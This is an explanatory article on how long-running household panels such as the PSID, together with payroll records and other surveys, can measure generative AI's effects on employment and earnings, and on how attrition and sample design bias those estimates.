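# Household panels and the long-run effects of AI on work: what following the same families reveals, and how attrition biases the estimates

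## What is a household panel, and how does it differ from other surveys of workers?

A household panel is a study in which interviewers return to the same families at regular intervals, often for decades, and ask each time about work, income, health and what the family owns. The best known is the US Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), which began in 1968 with over 18,000 people in 5,000 families and still collects data on them and their descendants. Researchers have long used such studies to distinguish people who stay poor from people who are poor for a year. They can now also use them to study the effects of generative AI, software that writes text and computer code on request, because a long panel, unlike most other sources, may record a person's work from well before AI reached the job until years afterward.

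### Who is in view, and for how long

The simplest survey is the cross-section, which questions each person once. It can show what share of accountants had a job, or used AI at work, in a given month. It has no earlier answers from the same accountants, so it can measure change only by asking them to remember, and people misremember. In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask the same questions at intervals, but of new people each time. *Longitudinal research design and analysis* (Menard, 2008) puts the US General Social Survey in this class, with little or no overlap of people between rounds.

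Repeated cross-sections measure net change well. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 workers are translators in one round and 80 in the next. The occupation's share of workers has fallen by a fifth, but researchers cannot tell from the data whether 20 translators left and nobody joined, or 50 left and 30 joined. They can partly address this by comparing people of the same birth years across rounds. Economists call these groups synthetic cohorts because their members may differ at each date, as IZA World of Labor's *The need for and use of panel data* explains.

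A panel is a data set that observes the same people at several dates. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate, is a rotating panel, in which each household takes part for a limited time before a new one replaces it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Redesign of the Sample for the Current Population Survey*, the sample has about 60,000 eligible housing units in eight rotation groups, on a schedule that dates from July 1953. Each group answers the survey for four consecutive months, skips eight, and answers for four more. A household that enters in January 2026 therefore answers from January to April in both 2026 and 2027, then leaves the sample permanently.

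In any month, the sample has eight groups, one at each interview from the first to the eighth. The groups at their first and fifth interviews were out of the sample the month before. The other six make up the 75 percent month-to-month overlap that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey* reports. The overlap with the same month a year earlier is 50 percent, because the groups now at interviews five to eight were then at interviews one to four.

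All of this overlap is in addresses, though, because the sample consists of housing units. *Longitudinal Sampling Bias?*, a forum thread at the data archive IPUMS, gives an example in which family A answers for the first four months and moves out during the rest period, and family B, now living at the address, answers for the last four. So a worker who loses a job and leaves town to find another also leaves the survey. Even a worker who stays is followed for only 15 months between the first and last interviews, which is short for any effect that takes years to develop.

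The Census Bureau's *Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP)* interviews the same people over a longer period, roughly four years according to *Longitudinal Surveys* (2020), and collects monthly detail on households and income. In *Methodological Issues for Longitudinal Studies*, the survey statistician Kalton still groups SIPP with the CPS as a rotating panel. He regards rotating panels as mainly for describing the population at a given date, and thinks most analyses of change in individuals need a cohort study or a household panel.

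A birth-cohort panel follows people born within a narrow span of years. The main American examples are the National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth. The older one, the NLSY79, started with 12,686 people aged 14 to 21 (National Longitudinal Surveys, *Intro to the NLS*). Interviewers saw them every year until 1994 and have seen them every two years since (NORC, *National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979*). The NLSY97 started with 8,984 people who were 12 to 16 at the end of 1996, and moved from yearly to two-yearly interviews after 2011 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor Market Experience, Education, Partner Status, and Health for those Born 1980-1984*). Members give the start and end dates of every job, from which researchers build a week-by-week work history. Those histories show that Americans born in the early 1980s had 9.4 jobs on average between their 18th and 39th birthdays (National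 Longitudinal Surveys, *Latest Information from the NLS*).

Each cohort covers only a narrow age range. Members of the NLSY79 are now in their sixties and those of the NLSY97 in their forties, so neither study can show how AI affects people looking for their first job in 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans a new youth cohort, the NLSY27.

A household panel starts with a sample of people of all ages from the whole population and observes each person together with the rest of their household. The PSID interviewed its members yearly until 1997 and has done so every two years since. Its British counterpart, Understanding Society, has run yearly since 2009. Benzeval et al. (2023) note in *A symposium on Understanding Society the UK Household Longitudinal Study* that it follows participants' children when they set up their own homes. Household panels have no planned last interview, and births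 to members bring in new generations, so the sample does not simply age as a cohort does.

Despite its name, a household panel follows individual people, because, as Buck and McFall (2012) stress in *Understanding Society*, households have no coherent existence over time. When a couple divorces, neither half is plainly "the same household", and a researcher who kept only the households that never changed would lose everyone who had divorced, been widowed or just left home. The household still matters because its members share income. A layoff that halves one partner's pay may cut the family's spending by much less, or may push the other partner into longer hours, and a study of workers without their families would miss both effects.

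An administrative panel links the records that officials keep on each person for taxes, payroll or benefits across years, so it needs no interviews. The largest American example for jobs is the Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics (LEHD) database. According to the Census Bureau's *LEHD Data*, it covers over 95 percent of US employment every quarter and draws on unemployment insurance earnings data, among other sources. Its job records begin in 1985 in the earliest states and around 2000 in most. The database follows workers for as long as they hold jobs it covers.

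Administrative files cover far more people than any interview panel, and nobody has to agree to an interview. The files describe jobs, employers, and workers' demographics and places of residence, but not a family's savings or the tools a person uses at work. They also lose people. In *Attrition from Administrative Data*, Foote and Stange (2022) studied graduates who move out of the state that holds their records and found the problem especially bad for high earners. Allowing for those moves raised the estimated effect of graduating from a flagship university by 10 percent.

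### Waves and weights

Each round of interviews in a panel is called a wave. Kalton points out that shorter gaps between waves are better for recall but cost more. With a two-year gap, a person who lost a job and found another in between has to remember both events and when they happened.

Few surveys give everyone the same chance of selection, so researchers use weights to correct the imbalance. In an invented town of 10,000 workers, 2,000 are low-paid and 8,000 are better paid. To get enough low-paid workers to study, a researcher interviews 100 from each group. A low-paid worker's chance of selection, *p*, is then 1 in 20, and a better-paid worker's is 1 in 80. The weight is the inverse of that chance, *w* = 1/*p*, so each low-paid respondent represents 20 workers and each better-paid one represents 80. Suppose 30 of the low-paid respondents and 60 of the better-paid ones use AI at work.

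- Without weights: (30 + 60) / 200 = 45 percent.
- With weights: (30 × 20 + 60 × 80) / 10,000 = 54 percent.

The second figure is the right estimate for the town. A sample is representative of a population when its estimates, after any necessary weighting, differ from the population's true values only by chance.

Weights make a large difference in the PSID because its founders deliberately included extra low-income families. *What Are We Weighting For?* (Solon, Haider and Wooldridge, 2013) used the survey's first wave to calculate the US poverty rate for 1967 and got 26 percent without weights and 12 percent with them, compared with an official rate of 13 percent. Weights can also grow so large that a few responses affect the results. In the CPS, one respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report to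 the Appropriations Committees* (2026), a net change of fewer than 50 responses could move the headline unemployment rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

In a panel, weights also compensate for members who have stopped answering. Statisticians give more weight to the remaining members who resemble the missing ones, and this corrects the estimates only to the extent that the two groups are alike.

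Another difficulty is that the population changes after a panel's sample is drawn. The weighted NLSY97 represents people born from 1980 to 1984 who were living in the United States in 1997, so it excludes anyone of that age who immigrated later. Germany's household panel began in 1984. Even if every original member had kept answering, that sample would not represent the East Germans who joined the country in 1990 or the migrants who came afterward.

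### What "an effect of AI" means

Solon and colleagues distinguish between using a survey to describe a population, for example by measuring its poverty rate, and using it to estimate a causal effect, that is, whether a change in one thing produces a change in another. The share of workers who use AI is a description, while the claim that AI lowered someone's pay is causal and requires comparing that pay with what the person would have earned without AI.

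Consider a customer-support agent who earned $44,000 in 2022 and earns $46,000 in 2026, after her employer brought in AI. Suppose that without AI she would now be earning $49,000. Then

effect = earnings with AI − earnings without AI = $46,000 − $49,000 = −$3,000.

AI has cost her $3,000 a year even though her pay went up. The $49,000 is the counterfactual, meaning what she would have earned without AI, and no survey can record it. Researchers have to estimate it, for instance from the pay of similar agents whose employers did not bring in AI. Their estimates can be right on average for a group but are rarely right for one person. The same subtraction works for employment, counting a job as 1 and no job as 0.

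"Without AI" also needs a definition. It could mean that this agent declines to use the tool while her colleagues take it up, that her employer never buys it, or that nobody has it. Her pay might be different in each case. Comparing firms with and without AI estimates the effect of the employer's purchase, but misses any effect AI has on both kinds of firm. If agents laid off by firms with AI apply to firms without it and hold down wages there by, say, $1,000, the gap between the firms is $2,000, which understates the $3,000 loss.

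### Exposure, use and adoption

The word "AI" in such comparisons can refer to separate measurements. AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with, whether or not the worker uses AI. Researchers usually build it from lists of tasks. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) used seven AI models to rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs from O\*NET, the US government's catalog of what each occupation involves. The largest difference from the dominant 2023 benchmark came from how much credit to give tasks that AI could help with only once somebody builds the connecting software, and had little to do with what AI can do.

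In a simplified example, an occupation has ten tasks, and AI can help with two directly and with six more given extra software. If those six count for nothing, the occupation's exposure score is 0.2. If they count half, it is 0.5, and if they count fully, 0.8. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?*, no data can settle which weight is correct. An estimate of what happened to "exposed workers" therefore depends partly on which workers researchers choose to count as exposed.

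Exposure scores are practical for panel research because they require only a person's occupation, which the big panels have recorded for decades. Researchers can therefore score people who were never asked about AI, but everyone in the same occupation, such as paralegals, gets the same score.

AI use is measured by workers' own reports, or by records, of using AI tools on the job. It varies within occupations, and a panel captures it only if the questionnaire includes it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) used 2024 survey data on European workers and found that occupational exposure strongly predicted who used generative AI, even after allowing for country and computer use, though some workers in the least exposed fifth of the workforce also used it. Exposure predicts use fairly well across large groups but poorly for any single worker.

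Adoption by the employer is a firm's decision to build AI into its operations, and it can differ from both. A company may install a chatbot that answers most of its customers' calls, while the agents who used to take those calls never use an AI tool. A designer may use an image generator daily on her own subscription without her employer knowing. Workers cannot easily report what their firm has done, particularly after it has let them go, so a household survey probably measures adoption less well than the other two. Linked employer records would measure it better.

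How far we can trust a household panel's results on AI depends on how much we learn from observing the same workers before and after AI arrives, beyond what larger monthly surveys of jobs already show, and on how much of that gain is lost when people drop out. In the NLSY97's 2023–24 round, 6,569 of the original 8,984 members, or 73 percent, gave an interview. If people whose work AI has disrupted are more likely than others to be missing, the panel will understate the disruption.

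## How does the PSID follow the same families for decades?

The PSID grew out of an effort to evaluate the War on Poverty, the antipoverty program of President Lyndon Johnson. The agency that ran the program, the Office of Economic Opportunity, had the Census Bureau interview about 30,000 households in 1966 and 1967 to find out how much it was improving people's lives. The office then asked the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan to follow about 2,000 of the poorer households by interviewing them for five years.

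James Morgan, the Michigan economist who became the study's first director, wanted the sample to include families who were not poor. In *The PSID and Me*, a memoir of his 23 years on the project, Duncan (1999) recalls Morgan arguing that it was at least as interesting to learn why families fall into poverty as why they climb out. A sample of only poor households cannot show how families first become poor, because everyone in it is already poor. Morgan got his way, and the first wave combined 1,872 low-income families from the Census Bureau's survey with 2,930 families from a new national sample.

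The national sample could describe the whole country, but at the official poverty rate of 13 percent it would have included only about 380 poor families, a small number to divide by age or region. The added low-income families, many of them Black, made such comparisons possible, and weights keep them from distorting national figures. A panel on AI would have much the same problem. If researchers recruited only people in highly exposed occupations, they could count those who left but would have no earlier record of those who joined from other occupations.

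The Michigan team also decided to keep interviewing people who moved out, especially grown children. According to Duncan, Hofferth and Stafford (2002), in *Evolution and Change in Family Income, Wealth and Health*, the team expected the new households to make up for families that dropped out and to keep young families represented.

### The following rules

The PSID interviews family units, which can be smaller than households. A family unit consists of people who live together and are related by blood, marriage or adoption, plus unrelated people who live together permanently and share income and expenses, so a lodger who keeps his own money is not included.

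Everyone who lived in one of the chosen families in 1968 became a sample person, someone the study follows for life. Children later born to or adopted by a sample person become sample people too. McGonagle, Schoeni and colleagues (2012), in *The Panel Study of Income Dynamics*, describe these people as having the "PSID gene", which children inherit from either parent but nobody acquires by marriage. The detailed rules are in the study's current handbook, *PSID-2023 Main Interview User Manual*, by Beaule, Campbell and colleagues (2025).

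Frank and Ruth Miller live with their daughter Carol, aged ten, when an interviewer first visits in 1968. All three are sample persons. By 1980 Carol is 22, has a job and rents an apartment. Because she is a sample person who has set up her own household, she becomes a split-off. Interviewers question her separately from that wave on and keep interviewing her parents. If she had moved into a college dormitory or joined the army instead, interviewers would have noted this on her parents' record and tried to interview her once she left.

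In 1984 Carol marries Dave, who is a nonsample person because his parents were not in the 1968 sample. While he and Carol live together, interviewers ask about his job and pay as well as hers. Their son Kevin, born in 1986, is a sample person through his mother. Dave's daughter from an earlier marriage is not a sample person unless Carol adopts her.

Carol and Dave separate in 1995. Carol and Kevin stay in the study, but interviewers stop asking about Dave, even if he is willing to continue, because his new household contains no sample person. His record runs from 1984 to 1995. It would continue only if Kevin, then nine, went to live with him. In that case, under a rule from 1993, staff would try to interview an adult in Dave's household to keep Kevin in the study. Before 1993, they did not follow a child under 18 who left to live with a nonsample parent.

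In 2010 Kevin rents his own place and becomes a split-off, the third generation of his family to have its own interviews. Suppose he answers in 2013 but refuses in 2015. Staff put him on a list of families to contact again and try him in 2017. If he answers, his record has a gap of one wave. If he refuses again or they can't find him, he has missed two waves in a row, and they stop contacting him from 2019 on.

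Until 1991, missing a single wave normally ended a family's participation, and people came back only if they moved in with relatives who were still taking part. Staff began approaching former members in 1992 and did so on a large scale over the next two years. Beaule and colleagues count 1,094 people who re-entered in 1993 and 1,741 in 1994, compared with 138 in 1991. Staff have continued to recontact families after a first missed wave.

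Staff stop calling after two missed interviews in a row, which now means at least four years after the last completed interview. A worker who loses a job, moves twice and avoids interviewers throughout that time would be dropped permanently, even if their life later became more stable.

Dave's case could also matter for research on AI. More than a quarter of the 24,536 people in the families interviewed in 2023 were nonsample persons. If someone like Dave lost his job to AI and his marriage then broke up, the study would have his earnings before the layoff and perhaps for a year or two after it, but no record of whether he recovered, even though he never refused an interview. The study would still follow Carol, so the data would show the effect on her income but only part of the effect on his.

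In return for this loss, the rules keep the panel roughly representative of the US population. Duncan explains that the people chosen in 1968 were representative, so the families they form and the children they have are representative of new families and births. This reasoning fails for people who immigrated after 1968, who had no chance of being chosen, so the study added samples of immigrant families in 1997 and 2017.

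### Growth and the cut of 1997

A study that adds a family whenever a child leaves home tends to grow. The figures below come from Beaule and colleagues, who group families by the sample they entered through.

| | 1968 | 1996 | 1997 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families from the national sample | 2,930 | 4,547 | 4,592 | 4,979 |
| Families from the low-income sample | 1,872 | 3,964 | 1,714 | 3,081 |
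| Immigrant families | none | none | 441 | 1,092 |
| All families | 4,802 | 8,511 | 6,747 | 9,152 |
| All people | 18,230 | 23,810 | 19,761 | 24,536 |

Between 1968 and 2023, the number of families in the study nearly doubled, while the number of people rose by about a third. The average family shrank from 3.8 people to 2.7, partly because a split-off adds a family without adding a person. Only 2,647 of the 2023 members had been in the original 1968 families. Turnover is large even between neighboring waves. From 2021 to 2023, 2,751 people died or left for other reasons, and 2,665 joined or returned, including 624 newborns, 677 nonsample persons such as new spouses, and 1,249 people who had been in the study before.

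Interviewing more families costs more, and the PSID has never had secure funding. The original five years ended in 1972, when President Nixon abolished the Office of Economic Opportunity and a federal health and welfare department took over the study. The National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds much basic research, became the main funder in the early 1980s, just as the Reagan administration tried to cut most of the agency's social science budget. Duncan and colleagues think the PSID would have ended then without three years of emergency money from the Ford, Sloan and Rockefeller foundations. In June 1997, COSSA (1997), an association that lobbies for social science, told its members that officials at the agency were again asking whether long-running surveys deserved their place in the budget.

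That same year the staff made the study's only large cut to its original sample. The notes to the 1997 data, PSID's *Panel Study of Income Dynamics*, describe the cut as a way to keep down the cost of collecting data. After discussing several plans, the staff chose to reduce the low-income sample by two-thirds. They would keep or drop all the families descended from one 1968 family together, so that researchers could still compare siblings and cousins in the families that remained.

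Late in the process, new money arrived because a study of child development was starting that year. Staff used it to reinstate dropped families that had a Black head and a child aged 12 or under. Relatives who did not meet both conditions stayed out, which broke up some of the family trees that the first rule had protected. The reinstatements probably explain why 43 percent of the low-income sample stayed in the study instead of a third. Because staff chose those families partly for having children, researchers should be careful when using the later waves to estimate how many Black adults of that generation became parents.

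In all, the cut removed 5,614 people and left fewer people with long histories in the study. The number of sample persons who had been in the study for at least five waves fell from 15,226 in 1996 to 11,699 in 1997, and was still only 12,983 in 2023. Studies of AI need long histories to show whether a worker's pay was already falling before the technology arrived. Someone dropped in 1997 at age 30 would have been 56 in 2023, with perhaps a decade of work left.

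### From yearly to two-yearly interviews

The PSID switched to interviewing families every two years right after the cut. The first wave on the new schedule was in 1999, and interviewers usually work from March until late in the year.

The wider spacing between interviews makes it harder for people to remember when things happened. Suppose a copywriter gives an interview in April 2023, loses her job that June, starts another in January 2024, and gives her next interview in October 2025. She has to recall a layoff from 28 months earlier and the length of a spell out of work that ended 21 months earlier. With yearly interviews each April, she would have reported the layoff after ten months.

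Researchers anticipated this problem, and in 1998 a National Science Foundation grant paid for a test with 600 PSID members who had described their 1996 work in the 1997 wave. The researchers planned to ask about 1996 again a year later, using different styles of questioning, and see which style brought answers closest to the first ones. One style was the event history calendar, in which a person places jobs and house moves on a single timeline, so that remembering a move in August helps to date the layoff that came before it.

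The PSID adopted such a calendar in 2003, covering two years. In *The Panel Study of Income Dynamics*, McGonagle and Schoeni (2006) cite research in which calendars produced consistently better recall than standard questions. They think the calendar helped fill the gap left by the missing yearly interviews. Researchers can use it to see roughly when a worker changed jobs and whether the worker spent weeks without work in between. Workers would still have trouble recalling small changes precisely, such as a cut in hours that lasted a few months.

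### What the interviews record, and about whom

Interviewers have asked about employment and income since 1968 and about pensions since 1976. They asked about wealth in 1984, 1989 and 1994, and have done so in every wave since 1999. The interview was short for much of the study's history, averaging about 20 minutes in 1973, when most interviews moved to the telephone. In 2023 it averaged 101 minutes, and most families completed it on the web.

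The work questions cover earnings, hours, weeks worked and periods out of a job. For the 2023 wave, staff assigned four-digit Census codes to the occupation and industry of up to four jobs for each of the two main adults, and recorded why a job had ended. Researchers can match the occupation and industry codes to AI exposure scores. Each wave collects earnings for the calendar year before the interview. Since the survey changed to two-yearly waves, it has also collected earnings for the year before that, so a full set of answers covers every year.

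Wealth matters because savings may let a family keep up its spending for a while after a layoff. The PSID asks about nine kinds of asset and debt, including home equity, stocks, retirement accounts, vehicles, businesses, and debts such as credit cards and student loans. When people know only a rough range or leave a question blank, staff estimate the amount.

Small changes in wording can affect these figures a good deal. Until 2017, one question asked whether the family held money in a list of places that began with checking and savings accounts and went on to government bonds and treasury bills. In 2017, interviewers followed it with a question about checking and savings accounts alone, and 57 percent of the respondents who had just answered no to the long question said they had such an account. Since 2019, the PSID has asked about the two groups of assets separately. A researcher who found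 that families had more in the bank in 2019 than in 2015 would need to work out how much of the rise came from the change in the question.

One adult answers for the whole family. Most of the detail concerns the reference person (called the "head" until 2017) and that person's spouse or partner. In a married couple, the head was the husband unless he was incapable of answering, and in the early years interviewers asked less about wives' work than about husbands'. Duncan and colleagues date the end of that imbalance to the 1970s, and since 2015 the PSID has collected the same labor income information for both partners. In 2023 the reference person gave 70 percent of the interviews. Many partners' jobs are therefore described secondhand, which is probably good enough for occupation or salary but less so for the software they use at work.

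Interviewers collect "considerably less detail" about family members other than the reference person and partner, according to PSID's *Survey content/variables*. Young adults are more likely to be in this group. McGonagle and colleagues report that in 2009 the study contained 7,396 people aged 19 to 39, of whom 1,696, or 23 percent, were neither heads nor wives. Among people in their forties the share was 5 percent. PSID has also reduced what it asks about this group. From 1999 to 2007 interviewers asked about every adult's earnings in the year between waves, but PSID's *Income and Transfers in Main Interview* shows that from 2009 to 2023 they asked only about the reference person and partner.

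The PSID has a coded occupation, a job history and earnings for every year for a 24-year-old paralegal with her own apartment. If another paralegal of the same age still lives with her parents, the main interview covers her in much less detail and omits her earnings in alternate years. If the first paralegal loses her job and moves back in with her parents, she too becomes an "other family member", and the detailed questions about her stop just after the event that a researcher would most want to follow. The same problem arises if AI makes first jobs scarcer, since more young people would then stay at home.

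The PSID fills part of this gap with a separate interview for young adults, the Transition into Adulthood Supplement. It began in 2005 with children the study had first examined in 1997. According to the PSID, since 2017 it has covered all sample children who are entering adulthood, with questions on employment, income, computer skills and career goals. Young adults answer for themselves, whether or not they have left home. In 2023, however, they could take part only if their family had taken part in that year's main wave, so both interviews missed young adults living with parents who refused.

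## What do today's data show about AI and work?

Most of the current evidence on AI and jobs comes from quarterly online surveys, payroll files and, in Denmark, a survey linked to official earnings records, all of which report faster than household panels. They show that between a quarter and a half of American workers use AI on the job, and that there has been no general loss of employment. The clearest warning sign is among workers aged 22 to 25, and economists disagree about how much of it AI caused.

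### How many workers use AI

The most detailed American figures on use come from the Real-Time Population Survey. Its organizers question about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 online every quarter (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026). They ask everyone with a job, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share answering yes rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's 2026 summary of the research, which has the same title. The true share may be higher, since people may not count the AI built into software they already use, such as automatic writing suggestions.

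Other surveys from about the same time give very different levels.

- In September 2025, 21 percent of workers did at least "some" of their work with AI, and another 27 percent answered "not much", according to Pew Research Center's *Experiences with AI in the workplace*.
- In October 2025, one worker in four had used generative AI for their job in the previous month, according to the Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality*.
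- In November 2025, the Real-Time Population Survey stood at about 41 percent, a figure that Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares with surveys of firms.
- In February 2026, 38 percent of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026).

Some of the spread between surveys comes from how they word their questions. Someone who asks a chatbot for a better phrase every two weeks could truthfully answer yes to the Real-Time Population Survey and "not much" to Pew. Pew's figure for September 2025 rises from 21 percent to 48 percent if we count the "not much" group as users.

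The estimates also depend on the recall period. The Federal Reserve's figure covers the previous month, while Pew's 2026 question was whether people "ever" use chatbots. The Real-Time Population Survey gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because its organizers also ask about the past week. A chart of their data by the writer Dror Poleg shows use in the past week at nearly four in ten workers in the second quarter of 2026. That is a little over five points below the 45 percent who said they use AI for their job. The Federal Reserve's one-month limit therefore probably explains only a small part of the 16-point gap between its figure and the Real-Time Population Survey's a month later.

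Another possible reason is the type of sample. The Real-Time Population Survey recruits through Qualtrics, a firm with about 15 million people signed up online to answer surveys for payment. Bick and colleagues weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey on age, education, occupation and other traits. The weights would not remove the bias if people who sign up for paid web surveys are keener on new software than others of the same age and education. This bias may be small, since the survey's early figures for ChatGPT use came close to those from a survey that sampled home addresses at random and included people without internet access. The Real-Time Population Survey also leaves out workers over 64.

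The surveys also disagree about the trend. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) repeated several of the Real-Time Population Survey's questions word for word with a different commercial panel, run by Dynata. They found that use leveled off in the mid-to-high 30s in the second half of 2025, while the Real-Time Population Survey recorded its strongest growth at the end of that year. The difference probably comes from who answered, since the wording was the same.

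Allen reports that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025. For the same period, the trade publication TechInformed reports an estimate from a Federal Reserve Bank survey of executives that 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted it. Both could be roughly right, because the first figure counts firms and the second counts workers. If one firm with 910 workers adopts AI and nine firms with ten workers each do not, 10 percent of firms have adopted it and they employ 91 percent of the workers.

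Within most occupations, some people use AI and others doing the same work do not. Bick and colleagues found that at least one in five workers used AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but more than seven in ten used it in only about 15 percent. Exposure scores explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in AI use between occupations, depending on the score. Among medical secretaries, 17 percent used AI, compared with a predicted 61 percent. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49 percent used it, about twice the predicted share.

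All these surveys measure AI use at work only among people who have a job. Suppose 400 of 1,000 workers use AI, and 100 of those who don't use it then lose their jobs. The share of workers using AI rises from 40 percent to 44 percent (400 of 900), although nobody new has started using it. We can't tell from the published shares how often this happens.

### Young workers in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the study that has attracted the most attention, uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. It follows full-time staff at a fixed set of these firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people at a time. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure and compares their headcounts since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

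Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent over the period, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If their numbers had grown as fast as in less exposed occupations, there would have been 110. The shortfall is

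1 − 89/110 = 19 percent.

In data up to July 2025, the same calculation gave 15 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among older workers. They also found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, though base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares.

The researchers call these results descriptive, and some of their checks weaken the link to AI. Highly exposed occupations also employ many college graduates. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller number is the better estimate if graduates did worse for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, but the larger one is better if a high share of graduates is mainly a sign of the kind of work AI does well.

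Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, so some of their later decline reversed that boom. But by November 2022 they were back to about where they had been in 2018 and 2019, and young workers in them kept losing ground for more than three years afterward.

The 19 percent probably overstates the shortfall for the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth fell behind those in the least exposed by 13 percentage points in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly survey. Changes to that survey's weights in 2024 may account for part of the difference, since the survey's gap is 5 points without weights. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed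 young workers did better than others in the national survey and slightly worse in the ADP data.

This study counts people as employed only while they work full-time for one of the selected firms. If a 24-year-old support agent leaves such a firm in March 2025, her record there ends and that firm's headcount falls by one, whether she has joined a startup, cut her hours to part-time, gone to graduate school or found no work. If she moves to another firm in the sample, she counts there instead, but most employers are outside it, including many ADP clients. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that some of the decline comes from young people taking jobs at firms they do not observe.

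The gap opened because firms hired fewer exposed young workers. Firms did not dismiss them more often after 2022; the rate at which these workers left their jobs fell at least as much as it did for less exposed ones. Many of the people affected therefore never appear in the ADP data. The data cannot show whether a 2025 graduate whom none of the firms covered hired found similar work elsewhere, took a job in a shop or stayed at home with her parents.

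### Danish workers before and after ChatGPT

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists, teachers and office clerks. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. They then linked the responses to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation.

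For each worker they could compare the months before and after ChatGPT appeared. Their basic calculation was

effect = change in earnings of AI users − change in earnings of non-users,

comparing people of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation. By December 2024, users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who did not use it and whose employers did not encourage it. A researcher with only that month's data might have credited AI with the difference, but all of it existed before November 2022. After subtracting it, Humlum and Vestergaard found an effect of about zero on earnings and on hours, precise enough to rule out an average change larger than 2 percent. The result held among people who used AI daily and among those who reported saving more than an hour a day.

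AI did change the work itself. Of users, 85 percent said they spent the time saved on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking AI output or detecting homework that pupils had written with a chatbot. Users also changed occupation somewhat more often than non-users. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed Danes, but the switchers were too few to noticeably change the average. AI may have helped them into new occupations, or people who are new to an occupation may find chatbots especially useful.

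The paper appeared in March 2026, but its earnings records end in December 2024. The share of Danes using generative AI at work rose from just under 24 percent in October 2023 to just over 56 percent in December 2025 (Elbrønd, 2026, *The use of AI is increasing*), so much of the growth may have come after the records end. The comparison of users with non-users also covers only people who worked in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it leaves out anyone whom AI had pushed out of those occupations before then.

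Humlum and Vestergaard partly address this with a second analysis that compares workplaces. They used the registers to track everyone who worked at a firm before ChatGPT's release, including those who later left. These workers' total hours changed no differently at firms that encouraged AI use than at other firms. This makes hidden layoffs at adopting firms less likely, at least up to the end of 2024.

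### Fears of losing a job to AI

Hartley and colleagues surveyed 25,146 Americans in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026 to compare what workers expect with what has happened. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent. The average was 25 percent among people who used it at work and 18 percent among those who did not. Among users, each extra ten hours of use a week went with an estimate about three points higher, even for people in similar occupations. Until the last round, the researchers asked only AI users about this risk, so the figure for all workers rests mainly on the March 2026 data.

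To test these fears, they used job advertisements up to February 2025 and the Current Population Survey up to November 2025. They linked survey respondents' answers from month to month to count moves from a job into unemployment. In occupations where exposure predicted ten percentage points more AI use, advertisements fell by 2.7 percent more than elsewhere, and the monthly rate of moving into unemployment rose by 0.14 percentage points from a base of about 1.1 percent. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero.

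The margins of error are fairly wide, however, and allow for a rise of up to 0.37 percentage points in the monthly risk of moving into unemployment. If the risk stayed at that higher level all year, a worker's chance of at least one move into unemployment would be about 16 percent instead of about 12 percent. The data rule out mass layoffs, but not a rise that workers in these occupations would notice. One version of the analysis, which used an exposure score based on records of how people use AI, showed a clear fall in job advertisements of about 11 percent. Hartley and colleagues distrust this result because firms already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI, in which case the cuts would have led to the AI use, not the reverse.

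The outcome data do not cover the period people were asked to predict. Someone who feared in March 2026 that they would lose their job by March 2028 may still turn out to be right. Because the survey is not linked to data on respondents' later jobs, the researchers cannot tell whether the most fearful people were the ones who lost their jobs.

### Why the American and Danish results may both be right

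Young Danes also lost ground in several exposed occupations, including software development and customer support. The two studies differ mainly in what they compare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, while Humlum and Vestergaard stay within the same occupation and compare AI users with non-users, or firms that encourage AI with firms that do not.

Suppose that every firm employing software developers cuts its entry-level hiring from 100 people a year to 80, whether or not it has adopted AI, while firms hiring nurses still take on 100. Comparing the two occupations shows a loss of 20 hires per firm, but comparing software firms that adopted AI with those that didn't shows no difference, because both made the same cut.

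Employers might all cut back because of AI, for instance if they expect to need fewer juniors soon and stop hiring before they have bought any tools. They might also all cut back for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as high interest rates or a slump in demand for software. The Danish result is consistent with both explanations, but it is evidence against the simplest one, in which firms install chatbots and then replace their juniors. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that the largest effect their data allow at adopting firms would explain only 0.14 points of the 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of jobs in these occupations.

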